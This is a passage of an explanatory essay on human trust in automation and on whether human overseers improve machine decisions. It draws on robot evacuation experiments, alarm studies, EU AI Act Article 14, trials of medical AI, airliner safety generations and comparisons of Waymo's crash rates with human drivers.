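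Giving people a larger role does not guarantee a better result. The US Navy's AEGIS system works much like Patriot, but the Navy prefers its crews to make the decisions and trains them to expect faults. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which had AEGIS, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of bias against automation. However, the crew seem to have misread the display under stress rather than distrusted it. If so, more trust in AEGIS would not have helped.

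### Following a robot through smoke

After an accident, investigators can seldom establish how much a crew trusted a machine, but researchers can stage an emergency and watch what people do. In one such study, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech asked volunteers to follow a robot to a conference room. In the main experiment, the robot guided half of the 26 participants badly on the way there.

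Once the participants were in the room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in through. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

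The researchers then made the robot's failures more obvious in small follow-up trials. For several people, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told them it had broken down, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016). In another trial, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Across all the conditions, 37 of 42 people followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 used the marked exit, R&D World reported.

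The 100 per cent result is less precise than it sounds, because only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot guide badly. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, about one in 18 groups of 13 would contain nobody who refused (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

People may have followed the robot for several reasons. According to GTRI, the university's research institute, the researchers suggested that people saw it as an authority figure. Some participants may have suspected that the fire was part of the experiment and assumed that nobody would let them be harmed. Others may have thought that the robot knew where the fire was, which could be a sensible assumption, since a robot that is bad at finding a conference room may still have a working link to the fire alarm. The experiment clearly shows that people followed the robot, but it is weaker evidence that they trusted it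 too much.

The result was very different in an online experiment, where self-reported trust in a robot guide fell by 53 per cent when the robot performed poorly. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of a virtual maze twice and let them choose each time whether to use the robot. A good robot found the exit within 30 seconds. One kind of bad robot took 90 seconds, and another stopped in a corner without finding the exit. People's reported trust agreed fairly well with their choices, with a correlation of 0.745 (1 would be perfect agreement).

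Differences between the two situations could explain this. People in the maze study were at their own computers and chose before entering the maze, after watching the robot fail at the task it would repeat. People in the building had to choose amid smoke and a ringing alarm, with the robot in front of them. Decisions people make about a machine when calm may therefore be poor predictors of what they will do in an emergency. But experimenters were also in the building, and their presence may have influenced people as much as the smoke did.

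*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023) describes a later experiment that came closer to the original. Researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning participants, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95 per cent followed it. The study had 112 participants, so it gives much better evidence that people will follow a robot during an alarm. However, participants do not appear to have seen the robot fail first, and the most surprising part of the 2016 experiment was that people followed the robot even after seeing it fail.

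The 2016 paper concluded that emergency robots must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* No machine works perfectly, so only the second option is realistic. Even a clear signal may not be enough, because 11 of the 16 people in the follow-up trials still followed a robot with an obvious problem.

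### False alarms and ignored warnings

People who trust a machine too little may ignore it when it is right. They can learn to do this from false alarms, as F-16 pilots did from premature ground-collision warnings.

In a laboratory study published in 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton interrupted students' work with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students answered the alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. The rest answered nearly all of them or nearly none.

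Matching the alarm's reliability in this way works poorly for people who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If half the alarms are true and they answer half at random, they miss half the real dangers. Suppose checking an alarm takes 1 minute and missing a real danger loses 10. Even if only a quarter of the alarms are true, ignoring one loses 2.5 minutes on average (0.25 × 10), so checking every alarm is better.

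When danger is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. For example, if 100 of 100,000 situations are dangerous, a detector that catches 99 per cent of dangers and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless situations will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be true, so someone who responded to alarms only as often as they were true would ignore about ten out of eleven.

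Professionals do not always behave like the students. In a 2009 study, Christopher Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible mid-air conflicts. About 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they did not appear to ignore more true ones or respond more slowly. They often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. Controllers can also judge the danger by watching the aircraft on their screens. False alarms probably do the most harm where the alarm is the only information people have.

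Telling people whether each warning was true can also lower their trust. In another of Khan and Buck's experiments, 57 people flew a drone in a video game and received warnings of possible system failures. The half who learned after each warning whether it had been true trusted the system less, which Khan and Buck thought might protect people from relying on it too much. But a trust score doesn't measure which warnings people then ignored, so it can't show whether the lower trust was an improvement.

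People may also lose trust faster than they regain it. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model that allows for this, based on data from 51 people who supervised simulated search robots. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on tasks like those on a building site. Their trust dropped sharply when the robot failed. An apology from the robot restored 44 per cent of the lost trust in a delivery task and 38 per cent in an information-gathering task. But the apology did not make the robot more reliable, so the recovered trust was not necessarily better calibrated.

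### Why a reliable machine can leave people unprepared

A more reliable machine gives fewer false alarms and fails less often, but people then have less reason to watch it and less practice at taking over. Shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the company's president tested the system. He wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, according to Kahn and colleagues. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground in 1995 after its navigation system failed and the crew did not notice for at least a day that the ship was off course.

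In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people operate a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. Participants caught 33 per cent of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and 82 per cent when it alternated between high and low. The average reliability was the same in both cases, so its constancy probably made people less watchful.

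A general tendency to trust machines does not seem to predict who will miss a failure. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the machine's reliability stayed constant. People whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency detected 53.4 per cent of failures, while the others detected 18.7 per cent. This may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but Lee and See say that this needs further research.

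The best-known meta-analysis of the problem, by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), combined 18 experiments and compared machines by how much of the job they did, not by how reliable they were. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the machine was functioning, but they performed worse and knew less about the situation when it failed. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The losses were most likely when the machine chose what to do as well as analysing information.

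Jamieson and Skraaning had already questioned how well such models describe complex work. They looked for the effect among professional operators in a nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to settings like this one. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect. The dispute matters less for cars, because most drivers are more like laboratory volunteers than trained control-room crews.

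Even if people do respond worse to the failures of a more reliable machine, the machine may still be safer overall. The number to compare is how many failures nobody catches:

uncaught failures = machine failures × share that people miss

The table uses invented figures for three versions of a machine.

| Version | Failures per 10,000 emergencies | Share that people catch | Uncaught failures |
|---|---|---|---|
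| Original | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Twice as reliable | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Ten times as reliable | 10 | 20% | 8 |

The second version fails half as often as the original but is slightly more dangerous, because people miss half of its failures instead of a fifth. The third is the safest, although people catch hardly any of its failures. An improvement is therefore most likely to increase the danger when it makes a machine reliable enough that people stop watching it while it still needs them to catch its failures.

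## Whether human overseers improve a machine's decisions

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This requirement assumes that a person who can override a machine will catch its failures and improve its decisions. Experiments can test that assumption.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a web page with the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists what a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do:

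- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias (relying on its output too readily)
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, but the article sets no time limits in seconds. Its stop button is also useful only if the system can stop safely, which an aeroplane cannot do in flight.

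Few of the machines in the earlier cases fall directly under Article 14. The Act excludes military systems, and it affects aircraft and cars only through their own safety rules. It applies directly to systems that classify emergency calls, sort emergency patients by urgency, or dispatch ambulances, police or fire crews, all of which appear in the list of high-risk uses on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

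The requirements are not yet in force for any of these. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. It cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons. A system put on the market before its deadline can stay on sale without meeting the requirements until its design changes significantly, so a dispatch system first sold in November 2027 could avoid Article 14 for years. The original Act limited this exemption for systems intended for public authorities, which had to comply by August 2030.

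The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standards turn the law's general wording into specifications that companies can follow to show compliance. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, shows that the one on human oversight was still under development in July 2026. The German standards body published the draft in August and took comments until 7 October (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). To save time, the European standards bodies may skip the final vote if the draft is well received. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that comments would then have to wait for the next version, so a fault that somebody points out now could remain in the first edition. Spain's AI authority, AESIA (2025), has issued its own guidance to use in the meantime.

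The draft covers time more directly than the law does. DIN lists sections on the overseer's reaction time, on overload, and on systems too fast for anyone to intervene while they run. It distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review afterwards. Review afterwards can improve the next decision but comes too late for the emergency that prompted it. The standard is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so each company will probably have to work out how many seconds its overseers need.

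### When an overseer raises accuracy

An overseer corrects some of a machine's errors and wrongly overrides some of its correct decisions. Let *a* be the share of decisions that the machine gets right by itself, *h* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects in time, and *f* the share of its correct decisions that the overseer spoils. Then:

joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

Suppose an overseer corrects 60 per cent of errors and spoils 5 per cent of correct decisions. In 1,000 decisions, a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time makes 50 errors. The overseer corrects 30 of them but spoils about 48 of the 950 correct decisions, so accuracy falls to 93.25 per cent. If the machine is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same overseer corrects 120 errors and spoils 40 correct decisions, and accuracy rises to 88 per cent.

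The table adds a more suspicious overseer, who corrects 80 per cent of errors but spoils 15 per cent of correct decisions.

| Machine alone | With the first overseer | With the suspicious overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 88% | 84% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 95% | 93.25% | 84.75% |
| 99% | 94.65% | 84.95% |

The suspicious overseer catches more errors but has worse results in every row of the table. Telling people to distrust the machine tends to raise both *h*, the share of wrong decisions they override, and *f*, the share of right decisions they override, and the result depends on the ratio of *h* to *f*. Oversight improves accuracy only when the machine's accuracy is below *h* ÷ (*h* + *f*), which is about 92 per cent for the first overseer and 84 per cent for the second. To improve a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, an overseer would have to be more than 99 times as likely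 to override a wrong decision as a right one.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but the two kinds often have very different costs. Oversight is worth having if:

(1 − a) × h × cost of a machine error > a × f × cost of a wrong override

Suppose the 95 per cent machine sorts emergency calls, and all its errors are heart attacks that it labels as minor. A wrong override sends an ambulance to somebody with a sprained ankle. If missing a heart attack does ten times as much harm as sending an unneeded ambulance, the first overseer prevents 300 units of harm per 1,000 calls and causes about 48, even though accuracy falls. At Three Mile Island, the wrong override was the more harmful error, because cutting the flow of cooling water did far more damage than unneeded water would have done. If a wrong override did ten times as much harm as a machine error, the same overseer would prevent 30 units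 and cause 475.

A second overseer can also be justified when one kind of error is worse than the other. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt police and border authorities. If either of two independent people can reject a match, and each performs like the first overseer, together they catch 84 per cent of false matches but also reject nearly 10 per cent of true ones. Overall accuracy falls from the machine's 95 per cent to about 90 per cent. That may be acceptable if detaining the wrong person is much worse than missing the right one. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will tend to make the same mistakes, so they would catch fewer false matches than this calculation suggests.

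In an emergency, delay can cancel the benefit of human oversight. If an overseer would raise a machine's accuracy from 80 to 88 per cent, but the machine has to wait for approval and one answer in ten comes too late to help, joint accuracy is 79.2 per cent (0.9 × 88), slightly worse than with no overseer. If the machine instead acts unless the overseer vetoes its decision, a late response only leaves some errors uncorrected.

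### How people and machines perform together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

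When people were better than the machine at a task, the two together outperformed either alone, but when the machine was better, adding a person made the result worse. In two of the experiments, the machines were each right 73 per cent of the time. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the machine's help. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with help, which was still below the machine's own score. This fits the formula, since people who are good at a task can usually tell which of the machine's answers to reject.

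Most of these experiments did not involve emergencies, and they used older machines than those in use now. As machines improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel review task, unless people become better at choosing when to intervene.

### Emergency medicine

Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues (2021) have already run a trial of the use that Article 14 will govern most directly. They tested a program in Copenhagen that checked emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. When it detected them, it alerted the dispatcher in only a random half of the calls. When the patient really was in cardiac arrest, dispatchers recognised it in 93.1 per cent of cases with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

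The program had found more cardiac arrests than unaided dispatchers did, but the dispatchers overseeing it apparently did not use this advantage to make better decisions. Its alerts were hard to use because only about one in eight turned out to be a confirmed cardiac arrest, so a dispatcher who doubted an alert was often right. Dispatchers also already recognised nine in ten of these cases, which left few where an alert could help.

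Wrong advice from a machine can lower people's accuracy by more than right advice raises it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases, X-rays and test results. Without AI help, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A reasonably accurate AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a model deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients, lowered it by 11.3 points. The clinicians corrected too few of the biased model's errors.

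A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from wrong advice from AI. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. The half who received sound advice scored about 85 per cent. The others, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, scored about 73 per cent. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial could not measure how much it helped, but the physicians clearly left many errors uncorrected despite their training.

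The physicians had 75 minutes for six cases, far longer than a dispatcher has with a caller on the line. In an earlier trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 physicians, some from emergency medicine, had an hour for up to six cases. Those with a chatbot scored 76 per cent and those with ordinary reference sources scored 74 per cent, while the chatbot alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians with reference sources. The researchers had written careful instructions for the chatbot and the physicians had not, so part of the gap reflects skill in using the tool. But lack of time does not explain why the physicians made so little use of it.

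### Six, eight and ten seconds

*Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) describes an experiment with much tighter time limits. People had 5 to 10 seconds to identify objects in road scenes, either alone or with an AI program. In one version, the program marked the objects first and the person checked them. In the other, the person answered first and had to reconsider if the program disagreed. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

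| Time limit | Person alone | Program first, person checks | Person first, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 15% | 22% | 32% |
| 8 seconds | 15% | 19% | 28% |
| 10 seconds | 38% | 18% | 30% |

At 6 and 8 seconds people did best without help, perhaps because they had no second opinion to consider. The jump to 38 per cent at 10 seconds is strange. Söffker and Shyshova suggest that too much time makes people inefficient, but a difference in the images or participants could also have caused it. The jump is therefore weak evidence that help works at 10 seconds.

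Their counts also give rough estimates of *h* and *f*. When the program answered first, people changed 882 of its 3,390 answers, rightly in 496 cases and wrongly in 386. If every change turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, people corrected about 63 per cent of the program's errors and spoiled about 15 per cent of its correct answers, raising accuracy from about 77 to 80 per cent.

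Söffker and Shyshova rate the program much higher, at 88.7 per cent, and conclude that it outperforms every arrangement that includes a person. That comparison is unreliable because the figure comes from a standard image-recognition test that does not measure the share of right answers. If the program really were right 88.7 per cent of the time, the same overseers would lower its accuracy to about 83 per cent. Without a comparable accuracy figure for the program alone, the experiment cannot show whether the overseers helped.

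An experiment by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues gives clearer evidence about the effect of time. People predicted students' results with help from an AI program that was sometimes wrong. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reports that they disagreed with its wrong predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. If *h* in the formula is set to those shares and *f* to 5 per cent, a machine that is right 80 per cent of the time would reach 85.6 per cent with an overseer who has 10 seconds and 89.4 per cent with one who has 25. A machine that is right 95 per cent of the time would become less accurate with either overseer.

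There is less evidence on whether human oversight improves decisions in disaster response. Domfeh and Dancy reviewed 51 studies, and many of the results they describe concern what the machine can do, such as drafting a response plan within seconds for people to validate. A fast plan saves time only if people can validate it quickly, and a check that takes a few seconds may catch very little. Domfeh and Dancy hold that human judgement should stay central, but the rigorous tests in real conditions that they call for would still have to establish this.

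### Making overseers more selective

A better overseer intervenes more often when the machine is wrong and less often when it is right. Researchers have tried several ways to improve oversight in this sense, but some take too long for an emergency.

A machine can display a confidence level for each answer. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that this helped people calibrate their trust, since they followed a program more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. However, the joint decisions did not improve. The researchers concluded that people also need knowledge the machine lacks, because someone who rightly doubts an answer still has to find a better one.

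In a flight simulator study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006), pilots used an aid that diagnosed whether ice was on the wings or the tail, two problems that need opposite responses. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were quicker to abandon a response that was not working. They also had evidence of their own, because they could feel how the aircraft was flying, and a trend on a display takes little time to read.

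A machine's confidence scores can be used to choose which decisions a person checks. Suppose the 95 per cent machine gives low confidence scores to 100 of its 1,000 decisions, and these contain 40 of its 50 errors. If the first overseer checks only those 100, they correct 24 errors and spoil 3 correct decisions, which raises accuracy to 97.1 per cent. Checking all 1,000 would lower it to 93.25 per cent. Rastogi and colleagues found that a similar policy helped, in which people got more time when the program's confidence was low and less when it was high. If the scores identify errors no better than chance, the 100 decisions contain only about 5 errors, and the overseer slightly lowers accuracy. Selective checking also misses every error made with high confidence, such as a Patriot battery's firm but wrong classification of a friendly aircraft.

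Jabbour and colleagues gave some clinicians explanations in the form of images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI model. With the biased model, these images recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, and that could have been chance. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no reliable benefit from explanations across their experiments. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, suggest that explanations mainly influence people when they are easy to interpret and match how people already think about the task. Such an explanation may persuade people of a wrong answer as easily as a right one. The overseer must also divide their attention between the explanation and the emergency.

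People may be less inclined to copy a machine's answer if they have to give their own first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this method alongside others that make people think before accepting advice. Together, the methods reduced reliance on wrong answers more than explanations did, although people liked them less. In Söffker and Shyshova's experiment, which allowed a few seconds per scene, asking for the person's answer first produced the most errors at 6 and 8 seconds. This seems to be because people gave up many right answers in the few seconds they had to reconsider. When the program's answer prevailed over the person's, it was wrong 574 times out of 743. The method therefore looks better suited to a diagnosis that can wait some minutes than to a collision warning.

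Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people supervise a simulated life-support system with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. This training happens before an emergency, so it takes no time during one. But people who have seen only one kind of failure may check for that kind and miss another. The physicians in Qazi's study, who had 20 hours of more general teaching, still missed many errors.

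Software can track how often people accept a machine's output and alert them when they rely on it too much. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada (2020) did this in an online drone simulation and found that a simple prompt got people to reconsider. Deciding when to prompt is hard, as shown by the chatbot that Ding and colleagues built to track trust. In a fast emergency, the prompt would also add another alarm, so a supervisor could use it more safely between emergencies, for example to call an operator in for practice.

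Of these methods, training on failures and a simple, well-tested confidence signal seem the most likely to work under time pressure, because the training happens beforehand and the signal takes only a glance to read. No good experiment has compared all five in an emergency task. Fike and colleagues found only six studies that met their criteria for research on trust and reliance under risk, and only one of those deliberately introduced AI errors. In that study, people's trust fell after the errors, but their reliance fell less. A method that improves answers on a trust questionnaire may therefore change decisions very little.

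### Decisions with no answer key

The formula requires someone who can judge which decisions were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this limits the whole idea of trust calibration. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI program which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The program correctly recommends the shorter path, which has no trees, and the hiker slips in the rain and is injured. The hiker was right to trust the program about distance, but the better question was whether to wait, turn back or look for shelter.

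Some problems have known options and outcomes, and calibration works for these. Others are ill-defined, so people first have to decide what they are trying to achieve. A cardiac arrest call is the first kind of problem, while Fukushima had become the second by the time staff were wiring car batteries to their instruments. In such an event, an overseer's value may lie in noticing that the machine is solving the wrong problem, which experiments with an answer key cannot measure. This is a good reason to keep people involved in slow, unfamiliar emergencies, but it is difficult to apply to a decision that must be made in two seconds, because nobody has time to reconsider the goal.

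*Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, by Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, reports on interviews and field trials with firefighters in Thailand. Many wanted a drone pilot to interpret what the drone had detected, because its automatic alerts could be ambiguous or leave out context. The pilot can explain an alert as well as accept or reject it. The study did not measure whether the pilot's interpretation led to better or faster decisions, and relaying a message through a pilot must take some time.

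### Does oversight excuse a flawed machine?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that by promising a human safeguard, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms that are not good enough to use. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economics institute ZEW, made a similar complaint in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

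The arithmetic strengthens Green's second objection. Oversight improves poor machines the most, so an agency could truthfully report that its overseers raised accuracy from 80 to 88 per cent. The system would still get 12 decisions in 100 wrong, and the improvement may distract from whether anyone should use the system.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not rely on oversight alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy, robustness and risk management. A machine that is tolerably safe only with an overseer should in principle fail those requirements first. How well this works depends on whether regulators judge the machine's accuracy separately or count the overseer as part of the evidence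 that it is safe, as Boeing in effect did with pilots and MCAS.

Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit both claims to public review. For emergency systems, this would mean measuring *h* and *f* with typical staff, realistic time limits and deliberate machine errors. The draft European standard covers part of this in its section on testing for automation bias. The test also has to count the correct decisions that overseers wrongly override, because a company that tests only whether overseers spot errors could still approve the suspicious overseer in the table.

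Green's argument is weaker for machines that are already in use because nothing better is available. An understaffed dispatch centre may have to choose between long queues and a program with human oversight, and even imperfect oversight could then save lives. But the centre would also need to compare these options with using the program without oversight.

### Who takes the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident even if they had little real control. This can protect the reputation of the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Three Mile Island is one of her examples.

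The Tempe crash partly fits her description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault, but Uber's design had left her as the only safeguard and given her almost no warning.

Blame sometimes falls on managers or companies rather than the person closest to the accident. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company in 2007. Ethiopia's investigators blamed Boeing alone for the crash of Flight 302. The AI Act places its duties on companies and public bodies, not on individual overseers. It requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training and authority.

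Article 14's requirement that systems enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias could still work against the overseer. An organisation might meet it with a training session and a signed acknowledgement. If the overseer later accepts a wrong answer, the signature is evidence that the organisation warned them, yet the experiments with clinicians suggest that people who know about automation bias will still miss errors.

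A fairer rule would hold overseers responsible only for errors they could have caught with the time and on-screen information they had. The organisation can check this in advance by testing how many ordinary overseers catch a given error. An overseer who misses an error that nine out of ten catch may have been careless, but if only two out of ten catch it, the fault lies mainly with whoever relied on a person to do so.

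## Whether the most advanced technology is the safest

If people catch too few of a machine's errors, one remedy is to buy a more advanced machine that makes fewer. But "advanced" can mean newer, more complex (with more software and sensors that interact in more ways) or more autonomous, and a machine can be one of these without being the others. For example, an oven timer switches off the oven without anyone's approval, but it is neither new nor complex.

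### Four generations of airliner

Passenger jets provide the strongest evidence that newer technology can be safer. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations and counts accidents that killed or seriously injured someone, averaged over ten years.

| Generation | In service from | Main new technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
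|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 (early 1980s) |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 (late 2000s) |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| Fourth | 1988 | Fly-by-wire | 0.04 (2025) |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers receive the pilot's commands and move the control surfaces. They can also limit a command that would, for example, raise the nose so steeply that the wings stall. Airbus reports 91 per cent fewer fatal accidents from loss of control in the fourth generation of aircraft than in the third, an improvement that came from these limits. Between the second and third generations, crashes into terrain fell by 87 per cent, which Airbus attributes to better navigation displays and terrain warnings that gave pilots more information.

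The first two rates come from decades when training and air traffic control were also worse, so only the third and fourth generations can be compared over the same years. Even then, the airlines that fly older designs may differ in other ways. Airbus has an interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

Two of Airbus's choices favour the newest generation of aircraft, the fourth. Airbus places the 737 MAX in the third generation, so both MCAS crashes count against older technology. It also leaves out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. If each generation made about 150 million flights in the decade, moving the two MAX crashes to the fourth generation and adding the 787 crash would change the rates to roughly 0.13 fatal accidents per million flights for the third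 generation and 0.06 for the fourth. The fourth generation would still have about half as many fatal accidents per flight.

However, fly-by-wire airliners are not new. They had made more than 257 million flights by the end of 2023, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates*, and engineers have had since 1988 to correct their faults. Their record is good evidence about the safety of a mature technology, but much weaker evidence about a design in its first year.

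### Robotaxis and human drivers

Robotaxis offer a test of greater autonomy. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published what appears to be the most recent peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars had 79 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), and 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

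The researchers built their human benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage, matched to Waymo's locations, road types and vehicle types. People do not report every crash to the police, so the researchers adjusted the human injury-crash rate on the assumption that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo's *Safety Impact* uses the same correction for a longer record, 271.3 million miles to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. Without the correction, the human figure would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 per cent.

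*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint that has yet to pass peer review, reached a similar conclusion with different funding. Its support came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. The researchers read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. Only 22 per cent met that test, including the doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68 per cent below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

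The choice of benchmark can still change the results greatly. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the difference. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Both found fewer injury crashes among Waymo's cars, but no single estimate of the percentage reduction deserves much confidence.

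An empty robotaxi also has no occupants to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS-funded study's driverless crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined driverless crashes above a minimum severity across all companies and found that someone was hurt in 28 per cent of them, compared with 66 per cent of similar human-driven crashes. Among occupied driverless cars the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap. These figures measure how bad the crashes are, not how often they happen. Having fewer people in danger is a real benefit, as Teoh and colleagues point out, but it does not show that the software drives better, and extra traffic from empty cars could cancel the benefit.

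Critics object that the average driver is too low a bar because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA makes the complaint in the title of *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). A comparison with people driving the newest cars addresses a related objection, that Waymo may simply have better vehicles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a Waymo study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Those figures imply that drivers of the latest cars had only about a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so replacing the driver made much more difference than replacing the car in this comparison.

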